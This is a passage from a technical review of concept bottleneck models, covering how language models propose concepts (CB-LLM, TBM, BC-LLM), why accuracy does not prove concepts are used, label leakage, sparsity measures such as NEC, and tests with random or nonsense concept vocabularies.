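The corrected scores are the surrogate labels for training. A pretrained language model feeds a layer with one unit per concept, and training maximises the cubed similarity between units and labels, as in Label-free CBM. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class.

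The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, but it also added class information to the concept labels. Suppose a positive review says the acting is superb but the film has no emotional impact. Its similarity might be 0.5 to "Lack of emotional impact" and 0.2 to "Engaging plot". The correction changes the first score to 0, because ChatGPT proposed that concept for negative reviews, and leaves the second unchanged. The labels then omit a complaint the review makes and still include a positive score for a plot it never mentions. A unit can match such labels fairly well just by recognising whether a review is positive. CUB's majority-vote labels have the same weakness. It is therefore unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from better concept labels and how much from the added class information.

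Some of the explanations that Sun and colleagues selected at random seem to result from this problem. One Yelp reviewer praises a restaurant's food and helpful staff and describes trying sushi for the first time. The five concepts that contribute most to the positive prediction are responsive concierge service, a quiet and relaxing atmosphere, engaging podcasts, quick and easy setup, and clear signage. All five are good things to say about a business, but only the first is even loosely related to the review. For a review of a Cirque du Soleil show, "engaging podcasts" is the concept that contributes most.

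The units seem to match their concepts much better on the texts that activate them most. The top five reviews for "Good breakfast options" are all about breakfast, and crowd workers gave such matches high ratings. A unit may well detect its concept when the concept is obvious and respond to the review's general tone otherwise. The embedding model could also cause some of the odd explanations, and a handful of examples isn't enough to separate the two causes.

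### Text Bottleneck Models: concepts from mistakes

ChatGPT wrote the concept vocabularies for CB-LLM without seeing any reviews from the datasets. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier introduced the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), which uses the data to generate concepts. TBM starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time by showing GPT-4 the texts that the current model gets wrong.

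Suppose a model that predicts star ratings has two concepts, "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality". One three-star review praises the food and ambience but complains about the limited menu. A five-star review praises everything. Both reviews score +1 on both concepts, so the model predicts the same rating for both. Given both texts and their ratings, GPT-4 can propose "Menu Variety", which separates them.

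Each of 30 rounds works as follows:

1. For every training text, the program finds the ten texts with the most similar concept scores and averages the model's errors on them. It selects the 20 texts with the worst averages.
2. GPT-4 receives a description of the dataset, the meaning of each label, as many of these texts as fit in the prompt, and the concepts already on the list. It proposes one new concept.
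3. A second prompt repairs faults such as an ambiguous question.
4. GPT-4 scores the texts on the new concept, and the program retrains the final layer. The concept stays if performance on 100 random training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

Each concept here includes a question, a list of possible answers, a guide to choosing between them and a number for each answer, usually +1, 0 or −1. GPT-4 also quotes the passages that support its answer, so a user can check each score against the text, which isn't possible with a cosine similarity.

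With 250 training texts for most datasets, TBM averaged 89.6% on three sentiment classification tasks, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It did worse on tasks that don't break down into separate judgements, such as fake news detection, where it reached 75.5% compared with 95.0% for GPT-3.5. Part of the problem was how GPT-4 answered the concept questions. When Ludan and colleagues had students answer the same questions, the median correlation between the students' answers and GPT-4's was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. For the fake-news concept "Fact Checking", GPT-4 answered that texts could be fact-checked without consulting any outside source.

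Three of the researchers also judged the concepts on six datasets. Only 1% were irrelevant to the task, but 25% were redundant and 15% leaked the label, meaning that the concept question amounted to the task itself. In five repeated runs on restaurant reviews, the mean squared errors were 0.29, 0.36, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.48. The two best runs both contained leaking concepts, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality". The acceptance test encourages leakage because a question that restates the star rating reduces the error more than a question about the menu, so it passes easily. But such a question explains very little about why a restaurant got three stars.

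The acceptance test also uses training texts, so it cannot reliably catch overfitting. When Ludan and colleagues cut the training set to 50 reviews, performance on new reviews peaked at around five concepts and then fell. The later concepts were too specific. One of them, "Menu Misrepresentation", never appeared in the runs with 250 reviews.

TBM is expensive to use because every prediction requires GPT-4 to answer a question for each concept. *ClinStructor* (2025) also criticises the repeated training rounds and proposes extracting all the features of a clinical text in a single step.

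Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, find concepts in the whole collection of texts instead of the mistakes. A small language model assigns topics to every text, and a clustering program groups similar ones, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities". The system then adds the groups to the classifier one by one, alongside a temporary connection that bypasses the concepts. When the classifier's dependence on the bypass stops falling, they treat the vocabulary as complete and remove the bypass. They designed the method partly in response to CB-LLM, which they criticise for ignoring leakage and for asking ChatGPT for concepts in general.

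*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an image classifier that also revises its concept list in rounds, removing concepts that contribute little to any class. After four rounds on CIFAR-10, the list had nine concepts. Some of the discarded concepts made sense given the class names, but either they did not appear in the images or CLIP did not detect them. Removing concepts sometimes left a class with none.

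### BC-LLM: proposals as guesses

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, also let a language model propose concepts from data, but they check each proposal against data not used to generate it. Unlike TBM, their method, BC-LLM, can also replace concepts it accepted earlier.

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which is how plausible each possibility is before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. In BC-LLM, each possibility is a set of K concepts, and each concept is a yes-or-no question about the input. Nobody can write out a prior over every possible question, since smoking alone gives rise to "Does the patient smoke?", "Has the patient quit smoking?", "Does the patient use any substances?" and so on. BC-LLM therefore treats the language model's tendency to suggest some questions more often than others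 as the prior.

The same language model also proposes the changes. BC-LLM begins with K concepts and revises them one at a time:

1. At the start, the language model lists short keyphrases for every input, such as "diabetes" for a clinical note.
2. BC-LLM drops one concept and picks a random half of the data. A regression finds the keyphrases in that half that best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
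3. The language model sees those keyphrases and proposes ten replacement questions, with a probability for each.
4. It answers the new questions for every input, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability if it is unsure.
5. BC-LLM uses the other half of the data to decide whether one of the new questions replaces the dropped concept.

The keyphrases are needed because thousands of clinical notes don't fit in a prompt. They also give the language model a statistical summary of the data instead of a few misclassified examples.

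### The accept-or-reject step

The decision follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to draw samples from a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly. Let c be the current concept, c′ the proposed one, and Q(c) the probability that the language model proposes c. The rule accepts c′ with probability

α = min{1, [p(c′ | data) · Q(c)] / [p(c | data) · Q(c′)]}.

Dividing by Q(c′) stops the language model's favourite concepts from winning merely because it proposes them often.

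Write S for the half of the data behind the proposal and H for the held-out half. Suppose the language model proposes concepts exactly as a Bayesian would after seeing S, so that Q(c) = p(c | S). By Bayes' rule, p(c | data) is then proportional to p(H | S, c) · Q(c). Substituting this into the formula cancels every Q and leaves

α = min{1, p(H | S, c′) / p(H | S, c)}.

Only one comparison remains: after learning its weights from S, how well does the model predict the outcomes in H with each concept?

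The formula also shows why Feng and colleagues split the data. If they gave the language model all of it, H would be empty, so the ratio would always be 1 and BC-LLM would accept every proposal. Giving the model none of the data would put all of it in H and make the check as strict as possible, but most proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow.

In one illustrative step, a model predicts readmission for 20 patients, split into two halves of ten, from a single concept. The current concept is "Does the note mention hypertension?" and the proposed one is "Does the note mention missed appointments?"

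In the first half, three of the five patients with hypertension returned to hospital, as did two of the five without it. The model therefore gives patients with hypertension a 60% chance of readmission and the others 40%. Missed appointments look like a better predictor. Four of the five patients who missed appointments returned, compared with one of the other five, so the chances are 80% and 20%.

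In the held-out half, each concept points the right way for six of the ten patients. The probability of the actual outcomes is

- 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 0.00119 with hypertension
- 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ = 0.00042 with missed appointments.

The ratio is 0.35, so BC-LLM has a 35% chance of accepting the missed-appointments concept. The two concepts are equally accurate on the held-out patients, but the first half made the model overconfident about missed appointments, and confident mistakes lower the new concept's probability more. If the new concept had been right for seven patients instead of six, its probability would have been 0.00168 and the ratio 1.40, so BC-LLM would certainly have accepted it.

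BC-LLM's actual calculation averages over all plausible weights instead of fixing them, and keeps the other concepts in the model. It draws one candidate from all ten, favouring those that fit the held-out data well and those that the language model rated as probable, and then accepts or rejects it.

BC-LLM occasionally accepts a worse concept, which keeps the search from getting stuck and produces a collection of models instead of a single one. It averages the models' predictions, and the share of models that contain a concept indicates how strongly the data support it.

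### Why imperfect proposals can work

The Qs cancel only if the language model reasons like a perfect Bayesian, and language models do so only roughly. Feng and colleagues therefore also prove, without this assumption, that the long-run share of time the procedure spends on the best set of concepts approaches 100% as the amount of data grows.

This is because every held-out case multiplies the ratio. Suppose switching to a worse concept lowers the average log-probability of an outcome by 0.05. With 100 cases, half of them held out, the ratio is about e^(−50 × 0.05) = e^(−2.5), or 8%. With 400 cases, again with half held out, it is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so BC-LLM will almost never accept the worse concept, even if the language model keeps suggesting it.

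The proof's most important condition is that the language model must have at least some fixed chance of proposing the right concepts. The method can use the data to reject bad concepts, but it can't find a good one that the model never proposes. The proof also assumes that one set of concepts is clearly better than all others, which fails when two questions are nearly interchangeable. Finally, the proof shows that the method tends toward the right concepts in the long run, but doesn't guarantee that any particular run will find them. The experiments used only five rounds of revision and kept about 20 models.

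The theorem also uses "right" in a narrow sense, to mean the concept set whose answers, as the language model gives them, best predict the outcome in data of this kind. If the language model misreads notes about smoking in a way that happens to predict readmission, those misreadings count in the concept's favour, so the theorem does not guarantee grounding. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring how uncertain a language model's concept labels are and accounting for that uncertainty in training.

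### Recovering concepts that are known to be true

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues used real hospital notes and simulated an outcome for each patient from five known concepts: whether the note mentions alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implies that the patient is unemployed or retired. Smoking lowered the odds of the outcome and the other four raised them. Because the outcome was artificial, the language model, GPT-4o-mini, had no prior knowledge of it to draw on.

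The researchers trained models with six concepts on 100 to 800 notes and compared BC-LLM with two simpler methods. In the first, a language model receives the most predictive keyphrases once and writes the whole list of concepts. The second is a boosting method in the style of TBM, which adds concepts based on the worst errors. A learned concept counted as a match if the absolute correlation between its answers and those of a true concept was above 0.5, and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

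BC-LLM recovered the true concepts better than both. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts. With 800 notes, the collection of models had narrowed towards the true concepts but still contained several wordings of the smoking question. This is reasonable because the data can't distinguish questions that nearly always have the same answer.

This is good evidence that the search works when the right concepts are easy to propose. The notes contained only the patient's main complaint and social history, and social histories routinely cover smoking, drinking, drugs and work. A language model given keyphrases from such text is likely to suggest all five concepts eventually, as the theorem requires. A harder test would use true concepts that are rarely mentioned or difficult to put into words.

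### Birds and hospital readmissions

For birds, Feng and colleagues divided CUB's species into 37 families and trained a separate model with four to ten concepts for each family. They hid the species names from GPT-4o-mini and asked it only for concepts that predict a label "Y". The Brier score in the table measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Brier score |
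|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% (61.4–74.7) | 0.428 |
| Ordinary image network (ResNet50) | 66.4% (61.3–71.6) | 0.457 |
| CUB's 312 human-labelled attributes | 65.8% (59.1–72.5) | 0.499 |
| Keyphrases shown once | 64.0% (57.3–70.7) | 0.452 |
| Label-free CBM's 370 concepts | 55.5% (48.8–62.3) | 0.651 |
| Boosting | 53.8% (46.3–61.4) | 0.577 |

BC-LLM comes first, but its interval overlaps with most of the others. The two lowest rows are more clearly behind. The results also depend on the language model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, BC-LLM scored 66.5%, but boosting rose to 64.0% and overtook the keyphrase method, which fell to 58.3%.

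The most direct evidence on the value of data comes from comparing the keyphrase method with Label-free CBM's list. A language model answered the questions in both cases, but the keyphrases came from the pictures, while the Label-free list came from class names alone. The keyphrase method scored 8.5 points higher, although the two lists also differed in length and in the language model that wrote them.

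More data also made the concepts more specific. With a third of the training pictures, the bunting models included vague concepts such as sharp beaks, which all buntings have. With all the pictures, the concepts moved towards features that tell the species apart. Yes-or-no questions can also reveal that an input doesn't belong to any of the classes. When the researchers showed the bunting model a dog in rainbow-coloured wings and asked about vibrant feathers, the language model gave a score of 0.5, with the explanation that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers.

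The readmission experiment used real outcomes. A hospital already had a model that predicted readmission for heart-failure patients from laboratory results and other tabular data, with an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted, so 0.5 is chance. Feng and colleagues trained BC-LLM on 1,000 patients to add four concepts from the discharge notes, and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose to 0.64, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.70. The keyphrase and boosting methods both reached 0.59, no better than the hospital's model.

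Four clinicians rated each concept's relevance to readmission from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged at most 2.1. About three quarters of the BC-LLM models included a concept about a history of drug use, which tabular records seldom contain. Some included one about whether the hospital had scheduled follow-up appointments, which is something the hospital could act on. But more than half included a "complex medical history", which is too vague to have a clear meaning. The ratings are evidence that the concepts are relevant, but not that GPT-4o answered the questions about them correctly for each patient.

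### More faithful or only more predictive?

These results suggest that showing the language model data makes its vocabulary more relevant. It may also help a little with grounding, since a concept drawn from the texts or pictures probably appears in them, unlike an arctic tern's breeding range. But grounding depends mainly on how the system scores the concept, and TBM's fake-news scores were poor even though GPT-4 had seen the articles.

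A language model that sees the data can also pick up accidental patterns in it. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from the first. The people who wrote the sentences left clues, so a model can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. TBM matched a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on SNLI, at 86.4%, partly by using concepts about only one of the two sentences, such as "Hypothesis Truthfulness".

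BC-LLM's held-out half protects against chance correlations, but not against misleading ones that hold throughout the dataset. If missed appointments happen to predict readmission among ten patients, the pattern will probably disappear in the next ten. But if doctors on the ward with the sickest patients use a particular note template, the template will predict readmission in both halves, so a concept that detects it will pass every check and then fail at another hospital. Feng and colleagues also found that showing the language model more than half the data tends to produce less varied proposals, which fit the dataset but may not generalise.

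*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary CBMs all share this weakness, because they learn which concepts correlate with a class and not which ones cause it. A model might predict lung cancer from both "smoker" and "cough", and a reader could wrongly conclude that suppressing a cough reduces the risk of cancer. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a causal graph built from data and background documents such as scientific papers.

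However, an explanation that includes an accidental concept can still be faithful. If the SNLI model depends on the second sentence alone, a concept list that shows this dependence describes the model accurately, even though the dependence is a flaw. Ludan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an ordinary network would have the same flaw but it would be hidden. Label leakage is more damaging, because a concept like "Overall Restaurant Quality" can be grounded and used in the prediction yet explain nothing.

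The advantage depends on the name being right. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. They reverse the usual order, training the units on the task first and then having a language model name them from the phrases that activate them most. To test whether a prediction relies on the units that most support it, they switch those units off and compare the effect with switching off the same number at random. A large difference shows that the prediction depends on those units, but the test doesn't check the names, which could all be wrong without changing the result.

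## Why accuracy does not show that concepts are used

Papers on CBMs usually report accuracy first. High accuracy shows that the concept scores contain the information needed to make the predictions, but that information need not match the concepts' names. A short algebraic argument proves this for the most common design.

### Two linear layers act as one

Label-free CBM's concept scores are W_c z, where z is the image network's output vector and the matrix W_c has one row per concept. The final layer multiplies them by a second matrix, W_f, with one row per class. The class totals are therefore

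W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z.

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so one linear layer could compute the same result as the two layers directly from z, without any concepts. Tapli and colleagues call this the "linearity problem". Training the layers one after the other does not avoid it.

For example, suppose the image network produces two numbers per image, and an ordinary classifier predicts "cardinal" whenever the first number exceeds the second. Its weights are (1, −1). A CBM on the same network has two concepts, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). To copy the ordinary classifier, its final layer needs weights a and b for which

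a(1, 2) + b(3, −1) = (1, −1).

So a + 3b = 1 and 2a − b = −1, which gives a = −2/7 and b = 3/7. For an image with the vector (4, 1), the ordinary classifier gives 4 − 1 = 3. The concept scores are 4 + 2 = 6 and 12 − 1 = 11, and the final layer gives −2/7 × 6 + 3/7 × 11 = 3. The two results agree for every other image too. The calculation does not use the concepts' names, so replacing "red head" and "crest" with unrelated words such as "invoice" and "Tuesday" would not change the accuracy.

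If z has d entries, the copy is exact for any linear classifier as long as d of the concept rows are linearly independent and the final weights are unrestricted. With the row (1, 2) alone, the final layer could produce only multiples of (1, 2), and adding the row (2, 4) would not change that. Real vocabularies are often long enough to supply d independent rows. For example, Label-free CBM's ImageNet network outputs 2,048 numbers per image, and its vocabulary has more than 4,000 concepts.

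A sparse final layer weakens the result. Suppose the final layer in the example may use only one concept. The best row is then (3, −1), which points about 27 degrees away from (1, −1). If the image vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the two classifiers disagree on about 15% of images. The choice of rows now affects accuracy, but a longer concept list makes a close match more likely. A third concept with the row (5, −4) would be only 6 degrees off, and the disagreement would fall to 3.5%.

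Without sparsity, the model would be equally accurate whether or not its units detected red heads, so its accuracy is not evidence about whether the units' names are right. The algebra does not prove the names wrong, because a unit that detects red heads perfectly may also be a linear function of z.

Tapli and colleagues prevent the collapse by placing a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers in the part of the model that computes the concept scores. Irrelevant concepts then lower accuracy by about 25 percentage points on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts to 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier without concepts. Training the final layer to imitate that classifier's outputs raises accuracy to 85.5%.

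The ReLU may not fully prevent leakage. The concept units are trained to match a vision-language model's similarity scores, which are linear in that model's image vector. The scores for a long enough list of irrelevant phrases could therefore still carry most of the information in the vector. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to check their final models for leakage.

### How many meaningless concepts are enough

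Many vocabularies have fewer concepts than the network has outputs, so the exact copy is out of reach. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much is lost in that case. They consider a concept layer of k rows filled with random numbers from a normal distribution and never trained. Let w be the weights that an ordinary linear classifier gives to the network's d outputs for one class. The best copy built on the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

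λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise,

where λ is the largest variance of the network's outputs in any direction.

In the proof, the k random rows span a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. The final layer can reproduce only the part of w that lies in this subspace. Since all orientations of the subspace are equally likely, that part has on average k/d of w's squared length. For a network with 512 outputs, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. The bound applies to the error in the class totals. Small errors often don't change which class has the highest total, so accuracy can recover well before the error disappears.

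Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that far fewer than d random concepts may be enough. They start from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result that if points in a high-dimensional space are measured only along a modest number of random directions, the distances between them probably stay almost the same. The number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. A random concept is one such direction, so the random scores roughly preserve the distances between images in the network's space, and a classifier can still separate the classes.

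The lemma covers a finite set of points, such as the images in a dataset. To cover every image the network might process, Schmalwasser and colleagues add the "manifold hypothesis", which holds that a network's output vectors lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In the same way, a position in space takes three numbers, but latitude and longitude are enough to specify a place on the ground. For a smooth surface with m dimensions, the number of random concepts needed is of the order of

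m · log(d V R / (τ ε)) · log(1/p) / ε².

Here ε is the distortion allowed in the distances and p is the probability of failure. V is the surface's volume, R measures its regularity, and 1/τ measures how sharply it bends. The number of concepts grows in proportion to m, but only logarithmically with d. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it cannot give the number for a particular network.

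With stronger assumptions, Schmalwasser and colleagues construct a final layer that recovers the network's original outputs exactly. They assume that:

- the surface is flat, so that every output vector a equals Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z has only m entries
- the network's own classifier is linear apart from a final softmax, with weights W_g
- the concept scores are σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

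The final layer first undoes σ, which leaves PUz. It then multiplies by the pseudoinverse of PU to recover z. This works because a random P almost certainly keeps the m columns of U independent. Finally, the layer multiplies z by U to get a and applies the original classifier to a.

Suppose every output vector of a network has the form (t, 2t, −t). A meaningless concept whose score is the sum of the three numbers has a score of 2t. Halving that score gives t, which determines all three numbers. One concept is therefore enough for a perfect copy here, although the theorem of Srivastava and colleagues requires three random concepts.

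Real output vectors probably lie on a curved surface, in which case recovering them exactly would take a more complex final layer than the linear one most CBMs use. If the surface is flat and the scores are linear, as they are in Label-free CBM, a linear layer can perform the recovery, because it is a chain of matrix multiplications. The construction shows that such a solution exists, but not that training finds it. In experiments with random concepts, however, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that as the number of concepts grew, the original outputs became easier to reconstruct and accuracy rose.

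*Concept Flow Models* proposes arranging the classes in a tree to make random concepts less useful. At each branching point, the model chooses between groups of classes using concepts reserved for that point. By the paper's analysis, an ordinary CBM needs about d random concepts to keep the classes separable, while a tree needs about d for every branching point. With d = 512 outputs and 50 branching points, the tree needs about 25,600 random concepts instead of 512. If the outputs occupy only m dimensions, however, each branching point might need far fewer than d.

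### Counting the concepts that matter

Srivastava and colleagues concluded from their theorem that a fair comparison of accuracy has to limit the number of concepts a model can use. They introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. A model with 200 classes and 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. To reach a chosen NEC, they train the final layer with 50 sparsity penalties, pick the version closest to the target, and remove the smallest weights until the count is exact. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5 because a user can easily inspect five concepts. They also report the average accuracy at six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

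VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's similarity scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around anything in an image that matches a free-text description. A language model proposes concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. The detector searches each training image for the concepts proposed for that image's class. A concept gets the label 1 if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. The system drops concepts that never receive a box, which removes many non-visual ones, such as "loud music". Some training examples are crops of a single box, labelled only with the concept in that box. The system learns the concept layer from these labels, then fits a sparse final layer.

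On CUB, the detector found 97% of the concepts that the human labels mark as present, but only 72% of its detections were correct by those labels.

The following table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. "Random" is an untrained concept layer. LM4CV is an earlier system that learns a short list of directions in CLIP's embedding space and names each one after the nearest phrase written by a language model.

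| Image network and dataset | Random | LM4CV | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 53.72% | 78.69% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 14.64% | 44.82% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04% | 3.77% | 24.27% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.37% | 3.63% | 41.97% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.49% | – | – | 60.30% | 73.15% |
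| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.91% | – | – | 53.51% | 75.79% |

Earlier models lose a lot of accuracy when limited to five concepts per class (an NEC of 5). Label-free CBM's accuracy on CUB falls from 74.31% with 25 to 35 weights per class to 53.51% with five. LM4CV does worst, partly because its final layer connects every class to every concept. An NEC of 5 therefore leaves it with five concepts in total, even for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the other models can choose a different five for each class.

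Srivastava and colleagues also tested the common practice of showing users only the five most important concepts. In models trained on CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's, so a list of five concepts leaves out much of what determines these models' predictions. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but that model already averaged five weights per class, so the deletion removed very little.

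De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that limiting NEC can leave a model with too few concepts if the images within a class vary widely. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. A pineapple may be growing in a field or peeled on a plate, and no single photograph needs the concepts for both. They propose counting the concepts that contribute to each decision. For a given image and class, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 4.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the two largest make up 98%, so the count is 2, although three weights are nonzero. The average over all images and classes is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). With a threshold of 100% instead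 of 95%, NCC equals NEC.

### Do few concepts mean honest concepts?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a small NEC controls leakage, and most of their results table supports this. With CLIP as the image network, the random layer is far less accurate than the best real vocabulary on every dataset. But with ResNet-18 on CUB, five random concepts per class reach 68.91% accuracy, about 15 points more than Label-free CBM's real concepts and only about 8 points less than the original network. This is probably because this ResNet-18 had already been trained on CUB's 200 species. Its outputs probably form a tight cluster for each species, so a few arbitrary directions can separate many of them. How much leakage a small NEC prevents therefore depends on the image network.

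The labels can also make the limit ineffective. VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If the model proposed "long orange bill" for a single species, every bird of another species gets the label 0, even if its bill is long and orange. As with CUB's majority-vote labels, a unit can match these labels by recognising the species. A vocabulary of 200 arbitrary words, one per species, could then match the network's accuracy with an NEC of 1. De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM with random words nearly matched the underlying network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

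Even a single score can identify every species. Suppose the species have numbers from 1 to 200, and the "red head" unit outputs the number s of the species in the picture. The final layer gives species i a weight of i and adds a constant of −i²/2, so the total for that species is

i·s − i²/2 = s²/2 − (s − i)²/2.

This total is highest when i equals s. For s = 2, species 1, 2 and 3 have totals of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The model therefore classifies every bird correctly with one concept and one weight per class. If the red-headed species are also numbered 137 to 200, a cut-off between 136 and 137 correctly separates birds with red heads from the rest every time. Task accuracy and concept accuracy are both perfect and the NEC is 1, yet "red head" explains almost nothing about why the model predicted one species rather than another.

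Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that NEC counts the scores the final layer uses and does not measure the information in each one. A small NEC also does not make the concepts suitable. When Srivastava and colleagues limited LaBo to an NEC of 5, its explanation for a photograph of a yellow-headed bird still included a sound, a "series of high, thin 'peeps'".

### A score can contain too much

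Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the problem using information theory. Ordinary training rewards a concept score if the concept can be predicted from it. The score therefore becomes "sufficient", meaning that it contains all the available information about the concept. The training objective does not make the score "minimal", meaning that it contains nothing else, so a score that encoded the entire image would still satisfy the objective.

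Write C for a concept, Z for its score and X for the image. The missing condition is

I(Z; X | C) = 0.

The condition is that the score should give no information about the image beyond whether the concept is present. The species-numbering unit violates this. Knowing that a bird has a red head leaves 64 possible species, and the score identifies the right one. If the 64 are equally common, the score carries six bits of information beyond its concept. The condition is stricter than one that only forbids leaking the class, because it also rules out information that is useless for the task.

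Almudévar and colleagues turn the condition into a training penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Random noise added to the scores obscures small differences, such as the one between 0.91 and 0.97.

The method was tested by withholding some known properties of the images from the concept list and measuring how much the concept scores revealed about them. One dataset shows a robot arm holding objects, and the task is to name the object's shape. An ordinary CBM predicted every concept perfectly and the shape 99.9% of the time. Its scores also removed 28% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, a withheld property related to the task, and 7% of the uncertainty about the arm's vertical position, a withheld property unrelated to it. With the method's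 strongest penalty, both figures fell to zero and concept accuracy stayed at 100%, but the model named the shape correctly only 24.9% of the time. About 75 percentage points of the original accuracy had therefore depended on information outside the concepts.

The penalty was much less effective on a vocabulary from a language model. On CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues used 64 of Label-free CBM's GPT-3 concepts and withheld the others. The scores of an ordinary CBM removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld concepts, and the strongest penalty reduced this only to 17.6%. Task accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. The researchers say that removing this information completely is difficult when images vary widely. Errors in the concept predictions may also contribute, since the predictions were only about 85% accurate and an error can itself reveal something about the image.

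The extra information also interferes with users' corrections. On some datasets, correcting many concepts at once increased an ordinary CBM's error, because overwriting a concept's score also erases the extra information the final layer was using.

Accurate concept scores do not rule out leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness as accurate concept prediction on the task's own data, which is close to grounding alone. On artificial images of coloured shapes, one of their concept layers made no errors, but a standard measure detected leakage in the final layer.

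### How much accuracy the concepts can support

If a model is more accurate than concept labels alone allow, the extra accuracy must come from something else. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy that labels alone allow by training three kinds of classifier on the human concept labels for each photograph, without the photographs. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while reported accuracies for concept bottleneck models are commonly above 70%.

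The figure is not a strict ceiling, because the crowd workers' labels contain mistakes and yes-or-no labels discard differences of degree that a graded score could legitimately keep. Most CBMs for CUB also train on majority-vote labels, which agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Still, label noise and the lost differences of degree would have to account for more than 30 points.

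To find where the extra accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each concept score could depend on. A classifier trained on concept scores from an ordinary ResNet-50, which combines information from the whole image, reached 72% accuracy. When the scores came from a network that computes each one from a small patch, accuracy was only 43%, close to what the human labels support. Most of the difference therefore came from information spread across the image, although concept names such as "brown head" refer to one part of the bird. When the researchers also trained the patch-based scores to predict the species, species accuracy rose again and concept accuracy fell.

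## Experiments that replace the concepts with nonsense

If a classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on what its concepts mean, it should do about as well with concepts that have nothing to do with its task. Researchers can test this by replacing the real concepts with a control vocabulary, a list of irrelevant or random terms, and measuring accuracy again. For example, if a bird classifier is as accurate with "invoice" and "Tuesday" as with "red head" and "crest", its accuracy is no evidence that it relies on the meaning of the bird concepts.

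A tie does not show that the bird concepts are bad, but the evidence for them has to come from somewhere else. A win for the real concepts shows that the content of the list contributes something, but not that each unit detects what its name describes. For example, LaBo's "breeds in Greenland" might well beat "invoice" at identifying arctic terns even if its unit does not detect where a bird breeds.

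### Descriptions attached to a class name

An influential early experiment of this kind tested a simpler relative of the CBM. CLIP can classify images without any training by comparing each image with a text such as "A photo of a hen" for every class and choosing the closest. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, replaced this single text with several descriptions. They asked GPT-3 for useful features for recognising each class in a photo. For a class c with a set of descriptors D(c), the score of an image x is

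s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x),

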